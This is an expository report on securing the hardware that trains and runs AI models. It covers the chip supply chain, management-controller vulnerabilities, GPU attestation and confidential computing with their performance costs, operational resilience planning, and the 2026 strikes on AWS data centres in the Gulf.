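# Hardware Security for AI Systems: Resilience, Legal Accountability and National Freedom of Action

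## What AI hardware consists of and who controls it

Hardware security for AI systems is the protection of the physical machines that train and run AI models. The central components of these machines are AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same work. Companies mount accelerators in servers and keep racks of these servers in data centres. An attacker may want to copy what the machines hold, falsify what they compute or disable them. A buyer barred by export law may want to obtain the chips themselves.

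Much of AI hardware security is ordinary computer security, with two complications. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. The chips are also scarce because very few companies can make them, and each chip passes through several countries before anyone uses it. Hardly any company designs, builds, owns and uses the whole machine, so people disagree about who should protect it and who should pay when the protection fails.

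### From design to customer

The designer of an AI accelerator, such as NVIDIA, lays out the circuits and supplies the firmware, the low-level software stored in a device that starts it and controls its hardware. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain that a device with secure boot, a check at start-up, runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The designer can therefore change how a chip behaves long after selling it, provided the owner installs the update. They think it may even be possible to write firmware for existing accelerators that stops them unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews permission. Several companies can share the design work. According to Epoch AI, a research group, Google develops its TPUs with Broadcom, and Amazon's chip unit gets help from Marvell and Alchip.

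NVIDIA owns no chip factories. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking. A foundry has access to the whole circuit and could in principle alter it, and no later update can remove an alteration from the silicon.

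The processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it. NVIDIA buys these from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and a process called advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of both this memory and this packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Memory and packaging were therefore the bottleneck, and a fire or blockade at a few plants would delay nearly everyone's accelerators at once. The processor leaves the foundry's production line roughly sixteen weeks before the finished chip ships, and other people can handle it during that time.

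Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the product, and server makers such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and Supermicro build it into servers with thousands of cheaper parts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) finds this stage much harder to trace than the others because so many components go into it. Anyone on the assembly line or in the warehouse can swap a part or load different firmware.

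*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey that covers electronic devices in general before turning to medical ones, lists opportunities for tampering at every stage from design to storage. Its most dramatic example, spy chips on widely used server motherboards, is an allegation that others have formally contested. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), most users need not worry about hardware backdoors, which are hidden ways into a device, but these matter a great deal when rival states have to trust the same data centre. Each state must then be confident that none of the companies involved, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, has secretly added a weakness.

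A government may intervene before the server crosses a border. The United States is currently the main exporting state, meaning the state whose law governs sales of the chips abroad. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that the H20, a chip then on sale in China, needed an export licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In February 2026 a licence allowed small shipments of the more powerful H200 to named Chinese customers, provided the chips were first inspected in the United States. The exporting state can therefore block a chip and, in this case, also physically handle it. The importing state can also refuse the chips, and when NVIDIA published its report, it did not know whether China would let the H200s in.

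The server is installed in a data centre, whose owner controls the doors, electricity and cooling. The owner is often the cloud provider, the company that rents out the computing, but sometimes the provider rents space in someone else's building. Carpinelli and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the global cloud market, and roughly half of the world's data centre capacity is in the United States. The provider's technicians can open the case, replace components, reload firmware or cut the power, and its administrators can do several of these things from another continent.

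Some AI developers, like Google, own their data centres and help design the chips. Others rent much of their computing, including OpenAI and Anthropic as Carpinelli and colleagues described them in January 2026. A developer that rents puts its most valuable property, the model's weights, on a machine that it may never see. Its customers have even less control over the hardware. A bank or a hospital sends questions to the model over the internet and gets answers, and it has little control beyond being able to stop sending questions.

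### The parts of a server that matter for security

A current NVIDIA rack, the GB300 NVL72, holds 72 accelerators. NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists four accelerators and two host processors in each tray. The host processors are general-purpose chips that run the operating system and send work to the accelerators through drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control devices. On each accelerator, the driver communicates with a small processor that can access everything in the chip, including its memory. A flaw in the driver or in that small processor's firmware is therefore serious even if the main circuits have no flaws.

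While an accelerator is working, its high-bandwidth memory holds the model's weights and a store of intermediate results that contains users' prompts. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026), a paper on protecting accelerators, lists both among the things to keep confidential. An accelerator's freedom from bugs does not by itself protect them. Network cards can read this memory directly, without going through the host processor, which speeds up training across many machines but means that the card's maker must also be trusted. Petrie and Aarne mention that Amazon fits its own network cards into NVIDIA's racks.

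The network links come in separate sets. One joins the accelerators to each other for shared computation, and another leads to storage and the internet. A third, the management network, connects the management controllers of all the trays in a rack, according to NVIDIA.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the server board. According to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, these controllers work independently of the operating system and allow remote control even when the server is shut down. Administrators need this to restart machines without travelling to the data centre. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that an intruder who gets into the controller's firmware can control the server remotely while bypassing the usual security tools. NVIDIA's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in such firmware and built nine working attacks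 for them. They write in *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* that one compromised controller can give an intruder lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of servers.

Attackers have used at least one such flaw. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2024-54085* entry describes a way to bypass the login on AMI's controller firmware. On 25 June 2025, CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack. According to The Stack's *CVSS 10 bug in baseboard firmware exploited in the wild*, it was the first controller firmware flaw on that list, and it let a remote attacker create an administrator account without a password check. AMI's firmware ships inside servers from Asus, HPE, Lenovo and others, so an operator could be exposed through a company it had never bought anything from.

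Power and cooling systems also give control over AI hardware. The GB300 rack needs up to 142 kilowatts, which it draws through eight power shelves, and it has leak sensors for its liquid cooling. Anyone who can switch off the power shelves or stop the coolant can stop the rack's 72 accelerators without direct access to them.

### Four kinds of harm

Attackers may read secrets from AI hardware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the Hermes attack, in which an attacker with physical access could intercept unencrypted traffic between the host processor and the accelerator and reconstruct an entire model. The main defence is confidential computing, which isolates data in hardware while the chip processes it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than twenty experts from industry, government and civil society,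 whose ten most important priorities include confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights.

Someone may alter the computation so that the machine runs but gives wrong answers. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes how a malicious foundry or design supplier might do this by changing the circuit so that the units that multiply and add wear out early. The chip would pass its tests after manufacture and start making errors later, when the customer is using it. The paper proposes this attack but does not claim that a foundry has carried it out.

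The service may be lost without an attacker. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 NVIDIA accelerators, work stopped 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. According to Meta figures cited by Petrie and Aarne, confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops. Anyone attributing a failure to sabotage has to distinguish it from these ordinary failures.

Finally, hardware may be diverted to a forbidden user. For example, a trading company might buy servers legally in one country and resell them to a firm that US export law bars from receiving them. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, observed that neither exporters nor the US Commerce Department had a reliable way to know who held AI chips once they had left the country. Unlike the other harms, diversion injures the state that made the rule rather than the holder, whose hardware works as designed. The AMI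 flaw could lead to any of the other harms, because its official record lists loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as possible results.

### Resilience, law and freedom of action

Operational resilience is the ability to keep an important service running, or to restore it in time, when something fails or is attacked. People who think in these terms care little about the cause. For example, a spare server can replace one disabled by either a burnt-out power supply or a saboteur.

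Legal accountability depends on what each party promised or was required by law to do, whether it fell short, and whether the shortfall caused the loss. In cases involving AI hardware, causation and the evidence for it matter most.

National freedom of action is a state's ability to act without another state or a foreign company being able to stop it. The European Union usually calls this strategic autonomy. Official language blurs it with resilience. Farrand's *The Economy–Security Nexus* describes the European Commission's chip policy as aiming to reduce dependence on outsiders so that the Union is more resilient to shocks from abroad. But the two goals are different, even if both are called resilience. A hospital wants its service back by morning after an outage, while a government wants to ensure that no foreign state or company can stop its hospitals from operating.

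Suppose a European hospital uses an AI model to sort emergency scans. The model runs on a server in a nearby data centre that belongs to an American cloud provider. One night the server stops because an intruder has exploited a flaw to overwrite the firmware of its management controller. A fix for the flaw had been available for a month. The replacement server cannot be delivered until the US grants an export licence.

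A resilience specialist asks how long the hospital can manage without the model and why no second machine took over. That points to the cloud provider, and to the hospital's managers if they never planned for an outage. A lawyer asks who wrote the faulty firmware, who did not install the fix and what the contracts said. Depending on the answers, the lawyer may hold the firmware company, the server maker or the cloud provider responsible. A defence ministry asks why the hospital needs a foreign licence to get the repair. It blames the exporting state, or its own government for having allowed the dependence.

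If a spare server instead takes over within a minute, the resilience specialist is satisfied. The lawyer still has a breach to examine, though little damage to claim for. The defence ministry has as much reason for concern as before, because the spare came from the same country as the original.

In practice, the hospital might not be able to name the parties. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the British innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations that supply or use AI. Of these respondents, 78% (about fourteen people) had only limited or partial sight of their own AI supply chain, and 28% (about five) had changed vendors over problems of trust or compliance. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is. Still, the participants included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and Lloyds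 Banking Group, and if people at such firms cannot see the whole chain, a hospital probably cannot either.

The study centres on eleven "grey zones", places where control and accountability are split or unclear. Most concern software, data or how organisations work together. Only one is mainly about hardware, and it covers small devices at the network's edge and equipment past the end of its support. The study lists weaknesses in data centre hardware, including altered controller firmware and chips from unverified sources, but presents no case of its own. It calls for accountability to be defined across the chain, perhaps with the help of insurance and regulation, but does not propose who should be accountable.

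*How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, Melina Beykou's 2026 commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, gives a plausible account of why the gap persists. Users lack the technical insight or bargaining power to make demands of companies several steps up the chain. Suppliers reply, reasonably in her view, that they are one link among many. Regulators struggle to write rules they can enforce across borders and across very different businesses. Our hospital signed a contract with a company that sells answers from a model, and an ordinary contract of that kind would not state whose firmware was in the controller.

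## How chips prove their identity and keep data secret

The server's chips can supply some of the evidence that the hospital's contract leaves out. A recent accelerator can identify itself, list the code it has loaded and sign that list with a key that its owner cannot extract. AI developers can use this signed list, called an attestation, to decide whether to trust a rented machine with their model weights.

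The most detailed public evidence concerns NVIDIA's accelerators, but it has gaps. NVIDIA publishes no full specification, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the system together from patents, a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer and their own experiments on an H100. The H100 belongs to Hopper, the first NVIDIA generation with these protections.

### Root of trust and secure boot

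The root of trust is the part of a chip that holds its secret identity key and checks the first code the chip runs. NVIDIA writes a different key into fuses in each accelerator's silicon during manufacture, and nobody can change it afterwards. As far as Gu and colleagues could establish, only one small security processor inside the accelerator can read the key.

Firmware has to be replaceable, so NVIDIA protects it with digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Secure boot applies these checks in a chain. On the H100, read-only code in the chip checks the firmware of the first processor to start. That processor checks the first piece of firmware for the processor that manages the rest of the accelerator, and this piece checks the remaining firmware before starting it. The firmware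 reaches the accelerator through ordinary, unprotected memory, but the accelerator makes its own copy before checking the signature, and altered code fails the check and does not run. According to NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset.

Secure boot prevents the chip's owner, as well as an intruder, from running altered firmware, because only NVIDIA can sign it. An operator that found a fault in the firmware could not repair it without NVIDIA's help.

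A valid signature shows that NVIDIA approved the code at some time, but an outsider may want to know exactly which version is running. The chip therefore calculates a hash of each piece of code, a short number derived from the whole file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The chip then combines its secret with some of these hashes to derive an attestation key. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, so altered firmware cannot sign as if it were the approved version.

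### One attestation exchange

Suppose an AI developer stores its weights in encrypted form on a rented server and keeps the decryption key on its own premises. Before it releases the key, it runs a checking program, the verifier. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, and Gu and colleagues describe essentially the same exchange:

1. The verifier sends the accelerator a nonce, a fresh random number. Without it, an attacker could record a good answer and play it back later.
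2. The accelerator puts the nonce into a report with 64 measurement records and signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates, each of which vouches for the one before, from the attestation key through the identity key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because the server's copy comes from a driver that an intruder might have altered. It also asks NVIDIA whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
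4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
5. It downloads NVIDIA's reference hashes for that version of the driver and firmware and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means failure.
6. It makes a similar check on the host processor. If both pass, the developer releases the key and the server can decrypt the weights.

The exchange normally happens once, at start-up, so it adds no delay to later requests, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A customer can also have an outside service do the checking. Intel offers such a service, and its sample result (Intel, 2026) records for each accelerator that debugging is off, secure boot is on and the certificates are valid, and gives one overall verdict of true or false. The hospital could ask its supplier for a result like this without understanding any of the steps.

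The exchange relies on NVIDIA's continuing cooperation. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists three online services that support it, one for reference hashes, one for verification and one for revoked certificates. Intel warns its customers that if NVIDIA's verification service is down, the combined check returns an error and no result. Intel can run the verification step locally, but the local version still gets its reference hashes and certificate status from NVIDIA. A customer that refuses to release keys without a fresh check may therefore be unable to start its model during an outage at NVIDIA, with which it has no contract. For a government worried about its freedom of action, this adds another foreign service on which it depends.

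### What a passed check proves

A pass shows that a genuine NVIDIA accelerator gave a fresh answer and that its firmware and settings match NVIDIA's reference values. If NVIDIA ships firmware with a security flaw, every accelerator that runs it will still pass until NVIDIA withdraws the reference values or the customer rejects that version. The measurements cover code and settings but not circuits, so an accelerator would also pass if a foundry had designed its adding units to wear out early. A pass also does not show where the chip is.

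Code that is sound at start-up can be compromised while it runs. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of them at NVIDIA, point out in *WarpGuard* that existing attestation for GPUs checks a program only when it loads. In their example, a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for a list but lets the user specify the list's length. An oversized list can overwrite the program's return address, which lets an attacker choose what runs next. The file on disk never changes, so its hash stays correct. Their system records the path a program takes through its code, on both the host processor and the GPU, and compares it with a map of permitted paths. It detected such an attack when they reproduced it on a small NVIDIA board for robots. But it relies on the operating system and drivers being trustworthy, so it would not help a developer who distrusts the operator of a rented server.

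People with legitimate access pose a separate problem. Many cloud providers manage their customers' programs with software called Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected machine that has passed every check and read what is there. Their system also measures the AI application and gives the keys only to it. It turns off the operating system's memory-dumping functions so that the administrator cannot use them to copy the keys.

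### The protected machine and its link to the accelerator

Confidential computing relies on trusted execution environments, parts of a processor that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter what runs there. On an NVIDIA system, the first such environment is in the host processor. Cloud providers use a program called a hypervisor to divide a server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor can normally read everything in them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this by encrypting each protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. The processor encrypts the data before it reaches the memory chips, so someone who taps them sees only scrambled data.

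The accelerator connects to the host processor over PCIe, a link that is easy to tap. Engineers routinely attach analysers to it when they debug new hardware. To protect data on the link, the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the accelerator first agree on a shared secret by a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret safe even from someone who sees every message. On the H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different channels and directions.

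The accelerator is not allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The hypervisor can read this buffer but cannot decrypt the data. The accelerator fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Each message carries an authentication tag, and the tag check fails if anyone has altered the contents. Both sides also count the messages, so a replayed message fails the check too.

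Weights and prompts are unencrypted inside the accelerator, because its circuits can only calculate with unencrypted numbers. A barrier protects them. Gu and colleagues tested it by acting as a hostile host and reading the chip's registers, which are small stores that hold its settings and status. They read all of the roughly four million register fields visible over PCIe. About 8% of the fields returned values with confidential mode off, and all but 0.22% returned zero with it on. In that mode, 1,042 fields still gave values, but NVIDIA does not document them, so the researchers could not tell whether any of them matter.

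The barrier also blocks the management controller. In confidential mode, Nertney and Mandakolathur write, the accelerator closes every path from the controller to customers' data and lets the controller read only anonymous information about the card's health. An intruder who took over the controller through something like the AMI flaw should then be unable to read patients' scans from the accelerator.

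Some information still leaks. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands but leaves much of the metadata readable, including pointers that mark a command's place in the queue. A hostile host could watch the pattern of work and might repeat, reorder or drop commands by changing the pointers. The researchers did not recover weights or prompts this way, but they could not fully confirm that the weights were safe in transit, because that path runs through closed NVIDIA software. They saw the software obtain encryption keys and had to infer most of the rest. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

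The accelerator's security guarantee can be no stronger than the host's. The host's virtual machine holds the session keys and the data before it goes to the accelerator, and its driver configures the accelerator. An attacker who gets inside the virtual machine does not need to attack the accelerator. Intel says that a GPU alone is not a complete trusted execution environment and recommends checking the CPU and GPU together. This dependence is a practical concern because researchers have published attacks on both TDX and SEV-SNP.

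Confidential computing thus moves trust from the operator to the manufacturers. A European hospital that uses it relies on NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, all American companies, rather than on an American cloud provider to keep its scans private.

### From one accelerator to a whole rack

A large model does not fit in one accelerator, so parts of it travel between accelerators over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. On Hopper, a protected virtual machine can use eight accelerators, but the traffic between them is unencrypted, so someone able to tap the links could read it. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left it unencrypted for speed. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink traffic, also for up to eight accelerators.

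NVIDIA's newest chip generation, Rubin, is in full production. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection across an entire Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 accelerators and 36 host processors. This gives the customer far more to check. In a session at the CC Summit (2026), NVIDIA listed attesting dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as a single system among its challenges. One bad device may spoil the result, since each accelerator handles part of the same model.

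New host processor features, Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO, would let an accelerator that has passed attestation read a protected virtual machine's memory directly, with encryption built into the PCIe link. This would remove the bounce buffer, and it would prevent some mistakes because programmers would no longer have to decide what to encrypt. Software support is arriving slowly. Linux gained the first pieces in February 2026, and Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's drivers at that time still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

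Other companies have similar components. Google backs its TPU v5p with its own security chip, Titan, and Microsoft has a system called Cerberus, according to dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026). Google's position differs from NVIDIA's in a way that matters for responsibility, because when Google rents out TPUs in its own data centres, it both vouches for the chip and is the operator the customer might want protection from.

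### The cost in speed

An operator would probably leave encryption off if it halved output. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the loss on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight Blackwell B200 accelerators. They ran each job with TDX and the accelerators' confidential mode on, and again with both off, using the same machine and disks. The main results below show the loss in output per second for serving (using a finished model to answer requests) and the extra time per step for training.

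| Job | Model | Accelerators | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 1 | 34–39% |
| Serving, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Serving, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 1.5% |
| Serving, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | about 3% |
| Training, 16-bit numbers | in-house, 41 billion parameters | 8 | 13% |
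| Training, mixture of experts | in-house, about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% |

Protection hardly slows the calculations themselves. One source of delay is the commands that the host sends to the accelerator, which each took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation. At about 12 extra microseconds per command, that would add roughly 2.2 milliseconds to each step. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that took 4.51 without protection. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a long sequence of commands and submitting it as one. In an artificial test, that cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

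The 34–39% loss has a related cause. The server normally copies each new piece of text back to the host while the accelerator works on the next. Confidential mode forces the accelerator to wait for the copy. A patch hands the copying to a separate worker so the accelerator can carry on. The table somewhat exaggerates the patch's effect, because the patched test used a much larger model, on which a fixed delay matters less. But in another measurement, the patch cut the time per piece of text from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the unprotected speed.

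Encryption between accelerators is harder to avoid. It reduced the speed of the links by 10–18%, depending on the type of transfer. Training slows the most because the accelerators constantly exchange results. Serving slows more when answers are short. On eight accelerators, the loss was 14% for answers of 256 tokens (pieces of words) and about 1% for answers of 2,048. Using fewer accelerators also reduces the loss. On MiniMax-M2.7, four accelerators had half the relative loss of eight and delivered 94% of their output.

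NVIDIA reports similar figures. On a newer B300 system running the Qwen3.5-397B model, output fell by between 1.0% and 7.5% across fourteen settings. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but the average across those settings is closer to 96%. Schambach and colleagues measured much larger losses on one H200, a Hopper accelerator, running Llama 3.1 8B. Output fell by 63% when the server handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64 together. A fixed delay per command reduces output most when a small model runs on a lightly loaded machine, so their figures are compatible with the Blackwell results.

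Confidential mode slows a single well-configured server so little that speed is a weak reason to leave model weights exposed. But an operator that turns it on without further configuration may lose a third of its output. The operator and the developers of the serving software are responsible for avoiding that loss, and confidential mode makes this harder by disabling the performance counters that engineers use to find slow code. NVIDIA disables them because an attacker could use them to infer what the accelerator is doing.

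The evidence is weaker for the largest training runs, which use thousands of servers and produce the most valuable weights. Asad and Grunseid tested one server and did not time attestation or start-up. On their system, confidential mode also blocks network cards from reading accelerator memory directly. This closes off a risk, but data bound for another server must then pass through both host processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training, so the 11–13% figure may not apply to the largest runs.

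### What the vendors exclude

NVIDIA's threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist, excludes denial of service. Nertney and Mandakolathur give the examples of a hypervisor that cuts off a customer's network or power. The accelerator destroys its session keys when it resets, so the attacker gets no secrets, but the service still stops. In the hospital's case, confidential computing might have kept the scans private from the intruder who overwrote the controller's firmware, but it would not have prevented the outage.

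The threat model includes some physical attacks. NVIDIA aims to resist what it calls basic ones, such as interposers on PCIe and on the host's memory. An interposer is a device inserted into a connection to record the signals. But the host's memory encryption comes from Intel or AMD, as the white paper acknowledges, so NVIDIA depends on another company to meet its goal for host memory. If that encryption fails, a customer would have to work out which of the two companies had broken its promise.

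The threat model excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe its internal wiring or high-bandwidth memory. They consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip, because its layers are dense and tightly packed. However, the weights are unencrypted inside the package, and a state that had seized a rack could accept ruining several accelerators to get them. Like hardware backdoors, this exclusion matters most to rival states that share a data centre, some of which want designs that all sides can inspect. It also matters to a developer whose weights a foreign intelligence service wants.

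The white paper ends with a legal notice in which NVIDIA gives no warranty that the document is accurate. NVIDIA also states that it has not designed or authorised its products for medical equipment, or for uses where a failure could reasonably be expected to injure someone, and that it accepts no liability for such uses. It is debatable whether a server that sorts emergency scans counts as medical equipment, and the hospital's lawyers would want to settle that before relying on the rest of the document.

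## The view that operators should answer for keeping the service running

NVIDIA does not promise to keep a service running, so someone else must take responsibility for that. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks and insurers, assign it to the operator, the organisation that runs the service people depend on. Specialists in operational resilience generally agree, because hardware fails whatever its maker does. Power supplies burn out, intruders find flaws in firmware, and in March 2026 Iranian drones hit data centres. A chip designer cannot prevent all of this, and it does not know what its customers use the chip for. The operator knows how long people can manage without the service and what could replace it, so it is best placed to prepare.

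A tested spare also lets a hospital keep sorting scans while investigators look for the cause. Attacks will probably become more common. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury jointly warned that the most advanced AI models already have greater cyber abilities than a skilled human practitioner and work faster and more cheaply. The three institutions told financial firms to get better at recovering from attacks as well as preventing them.

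### How an operator plans for loss

British financial regulators require a firm to list its important services and the resources behind each one. The firm then sets an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption to the service that it considers tolerable, and shows that it can stay within that limit in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Engineers use two narrower limits. *Reliability*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, defines the recovery time objective as the longest acceptable wait before the service returns, and the recovery point objective as the longest acceptable gap between the last saved copy of the data and the failure. The hospital from the earlier example might accept thirty minutes without its scan-sorting model but no loss of scans.

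Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, adapts this method to AI in his AI Resilience Framework. The hospital could follow the framework's five steps like this.

1. It maps everything that the scan-sorting service depends on. Small risks add up along such a chain. If a service with 99.99% availability cannot work without two others that are equally reliable, AWS's *Availability* multiplies the three figures and gets 99.97%. The expected downtime rises from 52 minutes a year to more than two and a half hours. The hospital's chain includes the model company and the cloud provider. It may also include NVIDIA's verification service, if the model company insists on a fresh attestation before it releases its keys.
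2. It classifies each dependency by how critical it is and how easily the hospital could do without it. A dependency is "substitutable" if another supplier could take over in time, "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced or manual form, and "irreducible" if the service stops without it. The model is degradable as long as radiologists can still sort the scans themselves.
3. It sets a limit for wrong answers as well as for outages, because a faulty model may go on responding promptly.
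4. It tests its fallbacks by using them. For Shelby, a fallback that exists on paper but has no staff or budget is not a control at all. If the hospital has cut its night shift of radiologists because the model does the sorting, the model has become irreducible, whatever the plan says.
5. It adds up its dependence on each supplier. A company that plays a minor part in five services may be critical to the hospital as a whole.

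This is a sensible checklist, and the fourth step is the most valuable because it shows when budget cuts have removed a fallback. But Shelby illustrates the framework with invented cases and gives no example of a firm that has used it. He also concentrates on model suppliers. A hospital could arrange a second supplier and then discover during an outage that both rent space in the same data centre.

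### Failures without an attacker

Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3, which is old by AI standards, stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, leaving 419 unexpected ones. The run used 16,384 accelerators for 54 days, or about 21.2 million accelerator-hours, so it stopped unexpectedly about once every 50,700 accelerator-hours. The table applies the same rate to other numbers of accelerators.

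| Accelerators | Average time between unexpected stops |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 years |
| 8 (one server) | about 9 months |
| 72 (one GB300 rack) | 29 days |
| 16,384 (the Llama 3 run) | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |

These figures are rough, because the rate comes from one run on one generation of chips and includes software and network faults. Still, a single accelerator is likely to last for years, while a system built from many of them stops several times a day, because in that kind of training one failure halts the whole run.

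Developers limit the damage from failures by saving the model's state at regular intervals, a practice called checkpointing. After a failure, they return to the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. If a developer saves every ten minutes and needs five minutes to restart, each failure wastes about ten minutes on average, five for the repeated work and five for the restart. At Llama 3's scale, this adds up to about 5% of training time. On 100,000 accelerators it would be about a third, so the developer would have to save more often, restart faster or keep training without the broken part. A finished model is easier to keep running, because separate copies can run on separate servers and a failure in one does not stop the others.

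All of this depends on someone noticing the fault. Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without an error message. A slightly defective multiplier, for instance, might give a wrong product only for certain numbers or only when the chip is hot. Error-correcting memory does not catch the error, because it detects changes to stored numbers, and this number was wrong before the chip stored it. In training, accelerators constantly combine their results, so one wrong value can spread through the whole model.

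Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected stops to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. In 2023, Google published a similar estimate of one event every week or two for its first Gemini models. Meta could count only the cases it caught, so six is a minimum. Operators look for the rest by giving each accelerator calculations with known answers, or by repeating a sample of the work on a second chip and comparing the results. Both methods use machine time that could otherwise earn money.

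For the hospital, such a fault might put an urgent scan at the bottom of the list while every monitor shows the service running normally. Shelby worries about the same problem in models that become less accurate as their inputs change, and his third step would help with both. If the hospital regularly sends the model old scans whose correct order it knows, it can detect errors from a defective chip, a badly updated model or even a sabotaged adding unit without having to identify the cause. The method can still miss a fault that affects only a few unusual scans.

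### Why cloud providers use availability zones

A cloud provider protects its customers from the loss of a data centre by keeping others ready. AWS divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three availability zones. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. The zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of each other, but far enough apart that a fire or flood would affect only one.

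AWS keeps its zones close together because many customers want synchronous replication, in which a change counts as saved only when a second zone has stored it too. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and it has to travel there and back. A copy 100 kilometres away therefore adds about one millisecond to each change, while a copy 5,000 kilometres away would add at least fifty. That would slow down a busy payment system considerably.

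The case for a second zone is that it can greatly reduce downtime. Suppose each zone is down 0.1% of the time, or almost nine hours a year. If the two fail independently, both are down at once only 0.0001% of the time, or about half a minute a year. A third independent zone would reduce this to a few hundredths of a second.

But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Brooker (2023), in *Exponential Value at Linear Cost*, shows that if each of N machines has availability A, and all of them depend on one building with availability D, the availability of the whole system is D × (1 − (1 − A)ᴺ). Brooker, an AWS engineer, was writing about machines in a single data centre, but the same formula describes zones in a single region. If a war puts a whole region out of service for six months once in a century, the region is down 0.5% of the time on average, which is 5,000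 times the figure for two independent zones. Adding more zones improves only the part in brackets, so it does not reduce the 0.5%.

AWS's list of the shared events that it designs its zones to survive includes power cuts, water shortages, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods, but not war.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit AWS's region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). AWS first said only that "objects" had struck one zone and started a fire, according to its notice in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Firefighters then cut the power to the building and its generators. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another had damaged a facility in Bahrain by landing nearby. Water from the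 firefighting made the damage worse. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military.

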